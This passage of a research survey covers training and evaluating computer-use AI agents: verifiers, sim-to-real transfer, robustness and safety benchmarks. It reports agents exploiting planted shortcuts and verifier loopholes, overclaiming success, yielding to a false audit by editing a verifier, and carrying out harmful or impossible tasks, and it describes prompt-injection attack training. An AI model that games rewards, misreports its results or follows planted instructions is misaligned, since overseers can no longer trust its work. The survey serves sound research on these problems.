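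| Judge and probe, untrained GPT-5.4 judge | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| Judge and probe, trained 4B judge | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |

The small trained judge matches GPT-5.4 on OSWorld and beats it elsewhere, although it was trained only on OSWorld tasks. *VeriCUA* concludes that the checking strategy matters more than model size. That seems right on average, though a larger judge helped a great deal on OSWorld. Every method does poorly on websites, and a verifier that is wrong more than a third of the time is an unreliable basis for reinforcement learning.

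The team then used the trained judge to reward a 4-billion-parameter agent. The agent solved 123 of 280 OSWorld tasks at least once in four attempts before this training, and 132 after it. It solved 128 when trained with the untrained 4B judge and 127 with ZeroGUI's method, so the trained judge's advantage was four or five tasks.

During this training, the judge's verdicts agreed with OSWorld's scripts 81.4% of the time, and the false-negative rate was 4.6%. Missed successes therefore account for at most 4.6 points of the 18.6% disagreement. Most of the other 14 points are presumably attempts that the judge passed and the scripts failed. For the untrained judge, the same subtraction leaves at least 12 points, so it's unclear whether training reduced false passes. Some of these apparent false passes may not be real errors, since OSWorld's scripts reject a fair number of good runs. The agent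 improved despite very noisy rewards, which suggests that the errors did not all reward the same shortcut.

### Planting exploits on purpose

All of these methods are meant to tell success from failure, but they don't measure how often an agent takes a forbidden shortcut when one is available. To measure this, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant their own shortcuts in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*.

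Researchers use text games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, and give the agent a mock file system alongside the game. In some games, a hidden file contains the solution. In others, the agent can find the game's source code, which has a bug that lets the agent win unfairly. Two-player games may have a file that exposes the opponent's instructions, or one that can change what the opponent reads. Because the researchers know where each shortcut is, a simple program can record whether the agent used it, without a judge.

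In one study, 12 models played sets of three games in a row. On average, they used a planted shortcut in 17% of these sets, with rates ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model that avoided one kind of shortcut often used another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the hidden solutions but exploited the bugs 28% of the time. These rates depend partly on the definition of a hack, which includes opening the solution file even if the model was only looking around.

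Other experiments tested a smaller group of models under varied conditions. For most models and games, harder versions produced more hacking. Given the GRPO calculation, this is a problem because agents try more shortcuts on the same tasks where one false pass has the most influence. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced but didn't eliminate them. In a series of ten Wordle games with memory carried over between games, a model that had used the hidden file once nearly always used it again.

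Developers could do the same on a desktop, for example by leaving a file with the expected answers in a folder that the task doesn't require. This would give an early warning if an agent started to hack during training. It can't show that an agent is honest in general, because an agent can learn to leave the planted file alone and still exploit a flaw that nobody knows about.

### A whole computer with five tests for each task

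The other approach is to improve the tasks and verifiers before training starts. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes this further than most. Its pipeline, WildAWM, uses only open models.

The pipeline starts by inventing 36 people, each with a job, named contacts and a few ongoing storylines. A coding agent then fills each person's computer one day at a time, adding messages, orders, calendar entries and files that follow from the previous day. The computers include 15 copied websites from *WebHarbor*, as well as services such as email that the agent reaches through text-based tools. For each day, the coding agent writes a program that makes the changes, and the pipeline runs the program twice to confirm that the results match. This produced 640 saved states, and tasks can start from any of them.

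One of the invented people is Lars Petersen, an audio-visual technician installing a wall of screens in a sports bar. On his eighth day, the task is to order a surge protector. The agent must find the client's approval in a chat and write a script that combines a stock list, a parts list and a PDF. It must then choose between two products with identical specifications on a copy of Amazon. Only the photographs show which one has the white body and digital display that the task asks for. Finally, the agent must write a note and message Petersen's assistant.

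Each task has a verifier with N yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion vᵢ compares the computer before and after the attempt, and may also use the agent's answer. The attempt succeeds only if all of them are met:

V = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N

One zero makes the whole product zero, so an agent that sends the message but never adds anything to the basket fails.

The pipeline then collects six attempts at each task, three of them with hints. The agents come from a pool that combines three models with six agent programs. A task has to pass five gates:

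1. The verifier, a language model that reads the evidence, and an agent that inspects the computer must agree on all six attempts.
2. The verifier must return a failure before anyone has done anything.
3. At least one attempt must succeed, and successful attempts must use the website, the text-based services and the command line, as the task intended.
4. At least one of the three attempts without hints must fail, or the task is too easy.
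5. The inspecting agent must stand by its verdict when the pipeline falsely tells it that an independent audit reached the opposite conclusion.

The pipeline includes the false audit because language models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, and the inspecting agent's judgments influence how the pipeline revises the verifier. Sometimes the agent accepts the false claim and edits the verifier to match. The pipeline detects the edit, reverses it and sends the task back for repair.

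About half of the candidates remained, for a total of 341 tasks. Producing each task took an average of 70 million tokens of model input. The tasks are hard even for strong agents, and GPT-6 Astra solves about 60% of them.

The pipeline also keeps notes on what went wrong with rejected tasks, and these notes show ways to pass without doing the job. If a task requires adding a recipe to an existing list, an old entry can satisfy the check. If a message only has to repeat facts from a website, an agent may be able to make up the message without visiting the site. Each note includes a fix for the task writer.

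Wang and colleagues tested how much each gate helped by removing one at a time, generating new demonstrations and fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on them. With all five gates, the average score over three outside benchmarks and the team's own test tasks was 31.9%. It fell to 22.6% without agreement between judges and to 24.1% without the check on the starting state. Removing any one of the other three gates lowered it by 2.6 to 5.5 points. Individual results were erratic, and the OSWorld score was seven points higher without the false audit.

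For the main experiment, they fine-tuned two models on successful runs from a set of 100 tasks, then used reinforcement learning on another 208. They tested both on eight outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before and after | Qwen3.5-4B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 69.6 → 80.8 | 26.4 → 45.7 |
| WebArena | 53.5 → 67.3 | 30.1 → 39.8 |
| QwenClawBench (personal assistants) | 57.9 → 61.4 | 44.1 → 48.4 |
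| ClawEval (personal assistants) | 38.0 → 54.7 | 26.7 → 36.7 |
| CUA-Gym | 53.7 → 66.0 | 21.4 → 37.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 33.2 → 49.2 | 18.2 → 22.5 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (partial score) | 13.2 → 21.7 | 0.9 → 1.0 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.6 → 26.3 | 7.0 → 9.0 |

Both models improved on every benchmark after training on only about 300 tasks, with average gains of 10.6 and 8.2 points. Much of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, GLM-5.2. For the larger model, fine-tuning alone added a net 93 solved tasks across the benchmarks, and reinforcement learning raised that gain to 129.

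The larger model learned from GLM-5.2 to do more of the work without graphical tools, so their share of its tool calls fell from 16.3% to 1.6%. That is a sensible way to finish office tasks, but it makes the gains weak evidence about clicking and reading screenshots.

### What six attempts can't reveal

The gates test each verifier against agents that are trying to do the task, but reinforcement learning rewards an agent for anything the verifier accepts. Suppose a loophole turns up in one attempt in a hundred. Six attempts have only about a 6% chance of including it, so the task will probably pass every gate. The agent may still find the loophole during training, and each time it does, the reward makes it more likely to use the loophole again.

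One of WildAWM's published examples seems to let an agent earn reward without completing the task. The agent must buy a friend a portable speaker with a particular shape, which is visible only in the photographs. The verifier checks for that speaker among the new items in the basket, and for a new message that mentions the speaker, its price and the basket. As described, neither check would stop an agent from adding several speakers and mentioning them all, without looking at a picture. If none of the six original attempts tried this, the judges had no reason to disagree.

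The judges may also share blind spots, because GLM-5.2 wrote the tasks and verifiers and was also both judges, the language model that read the evidence and the agent that inspected the computer. StepRM has a similar weakness because it learned to grade steps from another model's scores. The false audit tests only whether the inspecting agent yields to pressure about a verdict, not whether the verifier would accept a misleading file or message.

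An agent can also earn reward through partial credit. During reinforcement learning, a failed attempt can earn up to a tenth of the full reward for the criteria it meets. Even a small reward can have a large effect on training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale. If one attempt in a group of four scores 0.025 and the rest score 0, it gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as for a complete success among three failures. On a task that the agent can't solve, training therefore reinforces meeting the easiest criterion as strongly as it would reinforce a complete success. Partial credit was still useful overall, since the larger model's average score was 2.3 points lower without it.

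Some evidence suggests that the agent didn't find a major exploit. The same kind of verifier grades the team's 33 held-out tasks, so a general trick for fooling the verifiers should have raised the agent's score on them. Instead, the larger model scored 37.3% before reinforcement learning and 36.0% after it, while its results on outside benchmarks improved. But the run lasted no more than 64 training steps, so the agent may have attempted most tasks only 10 to 30 times. A longer run would give it many more chances to find gaps in the verifiers.

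Wang and colleagues found that their verifiers agreed with a majority of AI judges on 95 of 100 sampled attempts. They don't report how that figure changed during reinforcement learning. The most direct way to find out whether the agent had started to exploit its verifiers would be to repeat the comparison on attempts from the end of training and have people check the disagreements.

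## Does skill learned in simulation carry over to real interfaces?

Even an agent that earns its rewards honestly has proved itself only in the environment where it trained. If that environment is a copy, the next question is how much of the improvement survives in the real program. The best way to find out is to run the same tasks in both places, before and after training, and calculate the share of the gain that the agent keeps:

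R = (gain in real success) / (gain in simulated success)

If training raises an agent's score by 20 points in a simulated phone interface and by 15 points on a real phone, 75% of the gain carries over. Most results so far don't allow this calculation. InfiniteWeb and AutoGUIWorld, for example, raised scores on real software, but on tasks with no counterpart in the training environment. A low score on those tasks could come from their unfamiliarity as easily as from simulated screens that don't match the real ones.

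A copy can differ from the original in at least five ways, illustrated here with an invented payment app:

| Cause of a gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Appearance | The settings icon has a different shape |
| Behaviour | A switch works at once in the copy, while the real app asks for confirmation |
| Content | The copy has five contacts and the real account has five hundred |
| Timing | Pages in the copy appear instantly |
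| Grading | A verifier reads the copy's data, while a judge sees only screenshots of the real app |

Differences in grading can create an apparent gap even if the agent does equally well in both places.

### A phone simulated in a browser

*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a web page that looks and responds like an Android phone, with 12 everyday apps and 16 system apps. It doesn't run Android or connect to any company's servers. One structured file holds everything that can change, so a program can read, edit or copy the phone's state. Copying the file provides the identical starting points that GRPO needs. Comparing the file before and after an attempt also reveals changes nobody asked for, such as a message to the wrong person. Each simulated phone uses about 400 MB of memory, so one server can run hundreds.

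Qwen3-VL-4B received only ten GRPO updates, each based on eight attempts at each of 12 tasks. The reward is the share of a task's checks that pass, multiplied by any penalties that apply: 0.8 for reaching the goal with unwanted side effects, 0.8 for claiming success on a partly finished task, and 0.5 for reaching the goal but then giving up or carrying on. An agent that meets three of four checks and declares success gets 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

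Success in the simulator rose from 9.4% to 22.2% on 256 test tasks. The team then moved to a real phone, where every attempt takes longer and someone has to restore the apps afterwards. To decide which tasks to run, they sorted all 256 by how often each model had succeeded in four simulated attempts:

| Simulated result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At most one success before training, at least three after | 26 |
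| At least three successes both before and after | 21 |
| At most one success both before and after | 189 |
| Anything else | 20 |

They left out the 189 tasks that the model nearly always failed, because these had shown no gain in simulation that could transfer. They couldn't safely reproduce eight of the other 67 on the phone, which left 59. As a check, they also ran 15 of the 189, and both models failed all of them.

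| The 59 tasks | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 33.9% | 76.7% | 42.8 points |
| Real phone | 32.2% | 72.9% | 40.7 points |
| Gap | 1.7 points | 3.8 points | |

The trained model kept 95% of its gain when tested on real interfaces. One task was to publish a post in a Reddit community that requires a "flair" tag. The untrained model pressed the greyed-out Post button until it ran out of steps. The trained model pressed it twice, detected the asterisk beside the tag field, chose a tag and published the post, although its training had never included this requirement.

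Wu and colleagues accurately call the experiment an "existence proof". It shows that training in a simulator can produce behaviour that works on a real phone, but it involves one model, one phone and one attempt per task. The 40.7-point gain also applies only to tasks chosen partly because the simulated agent had improved on them. It amounts to 24 more completed tasks, which would be about 9 points if spread over all 256 tasks. A score near 73% on 59 tasks has a standard error of almost six points, so the experiment can't measure a gap of two to four points with any precision.

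The small gap before training is also partly a coincidence, because two opposite differences nearly cancel. For tasks that ask a question, the agent must type its answer into a form in the simulator but can answer freely on the phone. On 12 such tasks, the untrained model succeeded 2.1% of the time in the simulator and 25.0% on the phone. The published figures imply that it did about 8 points worse on the phone on the other 47 tasks.

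These results also depend on how the runs were graded. Qwen3.6-Plus judged the phone runs, and people then reviewed all 118 and found 12 wrong verdicts. The figures above include the corrections. With the original verdicts, the gain on the phone would have been 37.3 points and the share kept 87%. GPT-5.4 also made 12 errors on the same recordings, so a stronger judge wouldn't necessarily have helped.

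### When the copy behaves differently

MobileGym has only one version of each app, so researchers can't use it to find out which features of a copy make skills transfer. In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two versions. They started with 1,570 recordings of people using 50 real phone apps and had models rebuild the apps as web pages. For one version, the pipeline replayed each recorded task in the copy, compared the results with the recording and fixed any differences. For the other, it relied on tests based on what it had inferred about the app.

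The training tasks, the starting model (Qwen3.5-9B) and the amount of reinforcement learning were the same for both. The team then tested the agents on 100 matched tasks in simulation and on real devices, and averaged the results over three training runs:

| How the pipeline checked the copies | Gain in simulation | Gain on real devices | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against its own tests | 17.7 points | 9.7 points | 54.7% |
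| Against recordings of the real app | 16.7 points | 15.7 points | 94.0% |

This is the best evidence about what causes a gap between simulation and real devices. The two agents looked equally good in simulation, but one had learned much less about real apps. It succeeded in simulation and failed on the device in 18.3% of cases, compared with 10.0% for the other agent.

For example, in the real version of Meituan, a Chinese app for deliveries and local services, the first tap on "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation screen and changes nothing. In a copy the team built by an earlier method, the same tap turned quick pay off at once. A verifier that checks only the final setting in that copy would reward an agent for tapping once and stopping, which would leave quick pay on in the real app.

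The experiment comes close to isolating behaviour, but not completely. In an audit of ten other apps, checking the copies against recordings most improved the share of tasks in which actions had the right effects, from 85.0% to 93.8%. It also raised the share with the right data from 89.1% to 94.1% and the share with the right page surfaces from 90.4% to 93.7%.

The real-device tasks all came from apps the agents had practised on, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would do on new apps. The tasks also excluded irreversible actions. Such exclusions are common and understandable. For AutoWebWorld, Wu, Peng and colleagues tested their agent on the nine most stable WebVoyager sites and dropped those that often blocked it. Tests like these probably understate the gap between performance in simulation and on real interfaces, because they leave out some of the situations where real software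 is hardest for agents to use.

### Rebuilt apps against live ones

A developer also has to decide whether to train an agent in a copy of an app or in the original. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for mini-apps, the small programs that run inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. For each of 969 training tasks, an agent attempted the task in the live mini-app. A code-writing model then used the screenshots and actions from that attempt to build a small website that supported only that task and included a reward function.

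They trained the same agent, based on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, in three ways. People then assessed its attempts at 149 other tasks in live mini-apps:

| Reinforcement learning | Success on live mini-apps | Tasks completed | Time per training step | Cost per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.91% | 55 | – | – |
| Live mini-apps, rewards from a judge | 40.94% | 61 | 13.6 minutes | $240 |
| Copies, rewards from a judge | 41.61% | 62 | 6.2 minutes | $0.50 |
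| Copies, rewards from code | 42.28% | 63 | 6.1 minutes | $0 |

Cao and colleagues attribute the copies' lead to unstable apps and noisy rewards in live training. That may be right, but the lead is one task with the same judge and two with code rewards, so it is safer to call the results equal. Equal results are still a strong argument for copies because of the cost. A pass through 1,000 tasks with 12 attempts each would cost over $28,000 on live apps, mostly for renting phones. Building all the copies, including a set for testing, cost $302. (None of these figures include the computing needed to run and train the agent.)

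Comparing the two conditions that used copies isolates the effect of grading during training, and their results differed by only one task. This small difference is surprising because the judge and the code often disagreed. On copies of the test tasks, the judge passed 71.8% of the best agent's attempts and the code passed 49.0%. Perhaps the judge's mistakes were too varied for the agent to learn a consistent bad habit from them.

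Code rewards can be flawed too. In the paper's example, the task is to order a beef burger without onions. The agent gets half the reward if the basket contains a burger and the other half if it contains no onions. An empty basket contains no onions, so an agent that does nothing scores as much as one that orders the burger with onions.

The GUI-GENESIS agent also kept only about 53% of its gain when it moved from copied apps to live ones. Code rewards raised its success by 10.1 points on the copied test tasks but by only 5.4 points on the live mini-apps. The share kept is close to the 54.7% for self-checked copies in Trace2World, and GUI-GENESIS also checks its copies with tests that its own model writes. About 17% of the copies never passed those tests, but GUI-GENESIS used them anyway. Some of the loss may come from grading, because code graded the copies and people graded the live apps.

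### Adding copies to real experience

Simulated copies can supplement real software in training. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub. They fine-tuned one model on a small amount of data from other sites, and a second on the same data plus recordings from the replicas. Adding the recordings raised success on the four live sites from 73.4% to 83.4%. It also gave the second model more training data overall, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 10-point gain came from practice on these particular sites. A model trained on the project's full data, most of it from live websites, reached 89.8%.

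*PhoneBuddy* (Tang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by fixing reinforcement learning at 50 steps. People assessed each version of its 4-billion-parameter agent on 150 tasks on real phones. The agent completed 55 tasks after supervised fine-tuning, 61 after further training on real apps, and 68 when half of that further training took place in copies. At this mixture, the copies were therefore more useful than the training on real apps they replaced, but the team didn't test copies alone. Better rewards may explain some of the difference, because the copies came with verifiers while the real apps needed a judge.

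The copies were incomplete. *PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the copies were built, reports an audit of four of them against recordings of the real apps. The copies displayed 97.7% of the pages, weighted by how often people visited each one, but only 73.0% worked properly. An agent can evidently benefit from a copy with many missing functions, as long as the functions it practises are right.

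### Which skills transfer

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) goes to the other extreme, with screens that don't resemble any real app. Each shows a few unusual icons with random names, and clicking one leads to another screen. A typical task is to get from page 0 to page 6. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B there and then tested it, without further training, on 1,569 single steps from recordings of real interfaces:

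| Correct action | Steps | Agent was right |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the task complete | 230 | 96.09% |
| Type text | 129 | 92.25% |
| Click | 971 | 64.06% |
| Scroll | 8 | 62.50% |
| Wait | 231 | 42.86% |

The simulator never required typing, scrolling or waiting, so the 92.25% for typing must come largely from what the model already knew. The paper doesn't give the original model's scores on this test, so it is also unclear how much of the 96.09% for stopping came from the simulator. That figure covers only steps where stopping was correct, so an agent that stopped too early on other tasks could still score well on it. The low score for clicking fits the idea that the agent learned general skills, such as knowing when to stop, and mainly lacked knowledge of real icons, since choosing a target depends on recognising what is on the screen. But without the original model's scores, the results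 don't show that the agent learned those general skills in the simulator.

A static test like this is weaker evidence than live use because each question starts from a correct recording, so the agent never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. It can also score an agent too low, since it may count a valid alternative to the recorded click as wrong.

Single-step results can mislead even within the simulator. When the researchers replaced the icons' images and changed nothing else, the best agent's success on single-step tasks stayed at about 70%, but its success on longer routes fell from 52.4% to 7.5%. This comparison isolates the effect of appearance, though only between two simulated versions. Moving the icons had a smaller effect, reducing success on longer routes to 20.7%.

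The researchers also trained several versions of the model on the same 24,000 examples from real interfaces, then tested them live on AndroidWorld. The version without simulator training scored 12.1%, and the one with the full simulator training scored 15.5%, a difference of four tasks out of 116. This benefit is modest but more convincing than the static scores.

### Losing information between text and pixels

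Agents can also fail because they misread the screen. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) measured the resulting drop in performance inside MobileGym. Their agent learned from a text list of everything visible on the screen, which takes much less compute to process than images. At test time, a separate vision-language model produced the list from a screenshot. The apps, tasks and verifiers stayed the same, so only perception changed.

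Success fell from 87.5% when the agent was given a correct list of screen elements to 43.0% when a screen reader produced the list from screenshots. The screen reader got about a quarter of the elements wrong, mostly by leaving them out, and listed them in a different order from the one the agent had learned. In a separate test with an earlier version of the agent, the unfamiliar order alone lowered success by 21.8 points, even when every element was correct.

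The reader's errors were also systematic. When it got an element wrong in one attempt, it got the same element wrong in another 73.2% of the time, compared with 30.9% if errors were independent. If the reader always misses the button for deleting an alarm, the agent can't delete alarms, however often it tries. Random errors in the training data prepare the agent poorly for this because they usually affect other elements. An agent trained with random errors at the reader's own rates reached 52.0%.

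Xu and Wang had about 2,000 screenshots to close the gap. Training the agent on them gave 55.6%, while training the reader on them gave 80.9%. The improvement was specific to the apps in those screenshots. On two apps left out of its training, the reader's error rate fell from 26.3% to 7.6%, but the agent succeeded no more often than before.

The 44.5-point loss is probably larger than most developers would see. Xu and Wang chose a small reader and half-size screenshots under a rule that required a noticeable loss, although a reader twice as large with full-size screenshots still reached only 48.9%. Agents that work directly from screenshots have no separate reader that could lose information. The result is most relevant to the text-based world models described earlier, whose students may need to learn to read screenshots before they can use what they have practised. All the screenshots came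 from MobileGym, so the loss doesn't include the effect of any difference between the simulator and a real phone.

### Content and timing

No experiment here isolates the effect of content or timing. The MobileGym phone test used different contacts, places and posts from the simulator, and the agent still did well, so it can handle modest changes in content. But the phone's appearance and timing also differed from the simulator's. On tasks that involve changing something rather than answering a question, the trained agent's successful runs took 12.2 steps on the phone and 10.1 in the simulator. Cao and colleagues likewise found that live tasks sometimes took longer because of pop-ups and loading screens.

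MobileGym would be a good place to separate these causes. Its apps respond quickly, and the program waits 0.8 seconds after each action before taking a screenshot. Researchers could delay every page by three seconds, change nothing else and rerun the trained agent. They could then restore the original speed and fill the contact list with five hundred names.

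## What do real interfaces contain that the training data leaves out?

Slow pages and long contact lists make a real phone a little harder to use than a simulated one. Real devices also produce situations that synthetic data hardly contains, such as a banner that covers a button, a web page with text meant to mislead the agent, a task that turns out to be impossible, or a click that permanently deletes something. For example, about two in five ProCUA runs were perfectly linear, and AutoGUIWorld's runs have no lock screens or permission prompts.

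### Pop-ups, dead clicks and moved buttons

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, built ten working websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Eight models attempted every task on the normal sites and then on six altered versions, each with one type of disturbance. The scores below are the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching a page or filling in a form correctly, averaged over the eight models:

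| Version of the sites | Checkpoints passed | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.9% | – |
| Hidden decoys and broken-up text in the page's code | 49.8% | 4.1 points |
| 35% chance that an action fails | 46.1% | 7.8 points |
| Elements moved, rotated or resized | 45.8% | 8.1 points |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 10.9 points |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31.3% | 22.6 points |
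| Some buttons need a double click, with no explanation | 26.2% | 27.7 points |

All eight models (GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, three Claude 4.5 models, GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL-235B) did worse in every altered version. Computer science students passed every checkpoint in all seven versions. They needed about seven steps on the normal sites and ten when there were pop-ups or failed actions.

The double-click rule causes the largest drop but is the least realistic change, since few websites work that way. It mainly helps show what agents do when a click has no effect. In one run, an agent repeated the same action 92 times in a row. Agents also claimed success up to 5.3 times as often as they achieved it. Synthetic data contains few clicks that do nothing, so agents get little practice at handling them.

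Newer models have the same problem with more ordinary disturbances. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks, six running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, with 42 types of disturbance across 207 web and phone tasks. The share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts fell by between 13.8% and 78.6% in relative terms, depending on the framework. Safety scores fell too. However, some of the drop may come from agents running out of steps, because each run was limited to ten and closing a pop-up uses some of them.

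The obvious remedy is to put the faults into the training environment. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, did this on emulated Android phones, with 236 tasks and ten types of fault. Some of these come from the phone and others imitate the agent's own errors. They trained GUI-Owl-7B, an open model, with GRPO on normal phones, and then trained a separate copy for each type of fault. These are the shares of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts:

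| Fault during the test | Before training | Trained without faults | Trained with this fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 69.9% | 69.5% (average of ten copies) |
| Pop-ups, alerts and app switches | 43.2% | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| Parts of the screen fail to load | 57.6% | 58.9% | 66.5% |
| Clicks land off target | 59.3% | 62.7% | 67.4% |
| The screen stops responding | 42.4% | 42.8% | 44.9% |
| The agent gets caught in a loop of screens | 35.6% | 36.0% | 36.4% |

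Training on normal phones made the agent better at normal tasks but barely helped with pop-ups. Training with pop-ups raised its score by 11 points when pop-ups appeared and barely lowered it on normal tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B showed the same pattern. Neither model got much better at handling frozen screens and loops, and Gan and colleagues think this is because the agents rely too heavily on the current screen. That screen is enough for closing a pop-up, but recognising a loop requires remembering earlier ones. Demonstrations of recovery from long failures, like those Bu and colleagues generated, might work better, but Gan and colleagues didn't try supervised fine-tuning.

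Each copy trained on the same type of fault it was later tested on, which makes the test easier. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *ENVS*. They collected successful OSWorld runs with and without interruptions such as notifications, dialogs and windows opened by a simulated second user. They fine-tuned one version of UI-TARS-1.5-7B on each set, then tested both on 300 tasks, each with one interruption from a group kept out of training. The version trained with interruptions solved 29.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, and the other solved 28.3%, a difference of two tasks.

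Adding interruptions to reinforcement learning lowered the score on the interrupted test from 23.7% to 21.7%. Practice with one type of fault seems to help agents handle that type, but there is little evidence that it helps them handle surprises in general.

### Text written to mislead the agent

A web page can also contain instructions that someone planted to make the agent do something other than what the user asked. This is called *prompt injection*. The agent can't protect itself by ignoring the page, because the page also contains information it needs.

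*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent, Qwen3.5-4B, against such attacks inside WebWorld, a text-based simulator by Xiao and colleagues. A simulator can insert hostile text into any page without anyone attacking a real website.

Training had two stages. In the first, another model wrote form-filling tasks and earned a reward based on

1 − 2|p − ½|

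where p is the agent's success rate on the task. The reward is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. It is zero when the agent always or never succeeds, because GRPO can't learn from those tasks.

In the second stage, a third model learned to write attacks. The system took a run that a judge had accepted, replayed it up to a chosen step, inserted the attack and let the agent continue. The attacker received a reward only if the run now failed, so it was not rewarded for tasks the agent would have failed anyway. The agent then trained on a mix of new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and ordinary tasks.

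The test used 150 form-filling tasks, with some fields the agent had to leave alone and some buttons it must not press. The team ran each agent three times on every task, except against Kimi-K3, a strong model that had no part in the training, where they ran it twice:

| Agent | Simulator, no attack | Simulator, trained attackers | Simulator, Kimi-K3 attacking | Real browser, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
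| Before training | 74.9% | 48.1% | 23.0% | 25.6% |
| After training on tasks | 79.3% | 54.3% | Not tested | 44.4% |
| After training on attacks too | 81.3% | 57.5% | 30.7% | Not tested |

The agent improved in every test, but it remained easy to disrupt. Kimi-K3's attacks lowered its score by 51.9 points before training and by 50.6 points afterwards. The agent kept 38% of its attack-free score after training, up from 31%. About two-thirds of the gain against the trained attackers came from the first stage, before the agent had faced any attacks. But an agent that skipped the first stage reached almost the same score under attack, 57.0%, so neither stage seems essential for that part of the gain.

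These scores also depend on how the simulator responds to an attack. In about 13% of the cases where an attack turned a success into a failure, the agent took the same actions as without it, and only its final message changed. In one example, hostile text warned of a problem, and when the agent clicked the submit button, the simulator showed a notice that the submission was blocked. On a real site, a planted warning doesn't normally change what the submit button does. The team also didn't check that each task was still possible after the attack.

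The browser test was meant to show whether the agent's skills carry over from the simulator to a real browser. The agent did the same 150 tasks in Chromium, with three runs each, and a program checked the form it submitted. Its success rate rose by 18.9 points after the first stage, compared with 4.4 points in the simulator. Dividing the browser gain by the simulator gain would imply that the agent kept more than 400% of what it learned, which suggests that the two tests measure different things.

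The tests differ in at least three ways:

- The browser rejected badly formed commands that the simulator had accepted. These occurred in 132 of the untrained agent's 450 runs and 67 of the trained agent's.
- The descriptions of the pages had a different format.
- A judge graded the simulated runs, while code graded the browser runs.

Hashmi and colleagues didn't separate these effects. Badly formed commands probably explain little, since fewer than 3% of runs failed for that reason alone. Lenient grading and simulator errors probably matter more. Some tasks involved finding the cheapest option that met several conditions. In the simulator, the judge passed at least 40% of attempts at these tasks, but no agent completed any of them in the browser. The agents did clearly get better at finishing the job, since the share of runs that ended without submitting the form fell from 16.2% to 2.0%.

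The browser result is therefore good evidence that training in a simulator can make an agent better at filling in real forms, at least on pages made for the benchmark. But the team ran no attacks in the browser and never tested the attack-trained agents there, so we don't know whether those agents' resistance carries over to the browser.

### Requests that an agent should question or refuse

Supervised fine-tuning only on recordings that end in success gives a model no examples of stopping early for a good reason. Filtering often removes the few examples that exist. For instance, if a task asks for a file that isn't there, a verifier that checks for the finished file will mark the attempt as failed even when the agent correctly reports that the file is missing.

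Reinforcement learning has the same problem. The agent learns nothing from an impossible task if every attempt fails, and on a possible task, giving up always scores worse than succeeding. Training therefore encourages the agent to continue and never to stop, unless the developers include tasks where stopping earns the reward.

In the *ENVS* experiment, UI-TARS got worse at refusing impossible requests after fine-tuning on successful runs without interruptions. In a test where the thing it had to find wasn't on the screen, it correctly refused 14.8% of requests before the training and 1.9% after. The version trained on interrupted runs refused 16.7%. All three scores are poor. They fit a test with 54 requests, which would mean 8, 1 and 9 correct refusals. Zhou and colleagues suggest that interruptions teach an agent to look more carefully and wait. That may be right, but a single comparison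 on so few requests can't establish it.

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) call an agent's tendency to keep pursuing a task regardless of problems *blind goal-directedness*. They wrote 90 desktop tasks of three types. Some look harmless until the agent opens a file and finds threats or private information in it. Some are ambiguous, such as a request to run "the script" that tidies a folder when there are two scripts and one deletes everything. Others are contradictory or impossible, such as creating a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk.

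On average, the nine tested models set out to do the wrong thing in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 set out to do the wrong thing least often, in 63.3% of tasks. Small models did less damage, mainly because they often failed to finish what they had started. The rates don't apply to ordinary use because the team refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour. The models are also from 2025.

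Asking the models to consider safety and feasibility, and to reflect before each step, helped a lot in some cases. For Claude Opus 4, the rate of bad intentions fell to 21.1%. But in one run, o4-mini wrote that the file permissions it had been asked to set were insecure, recommended safer ones, and then typed the insecure command anyway.

OS-BLIND, a larger benchmark from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), has 300 tasks whose instructions sound harmless but lead to harm. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided the harmful result in 27.0% of tasks, Qwen3.7-Plus in 5.0%, and EvoCUA-32B and OpenCUA-72B in 2.3% each. The last two are among the agents trained on the kinds of data described earlier. These figures may overstate how cautious the agents are, because an agent that tries to do the harmful thing and fails also counts as having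 avoided it.

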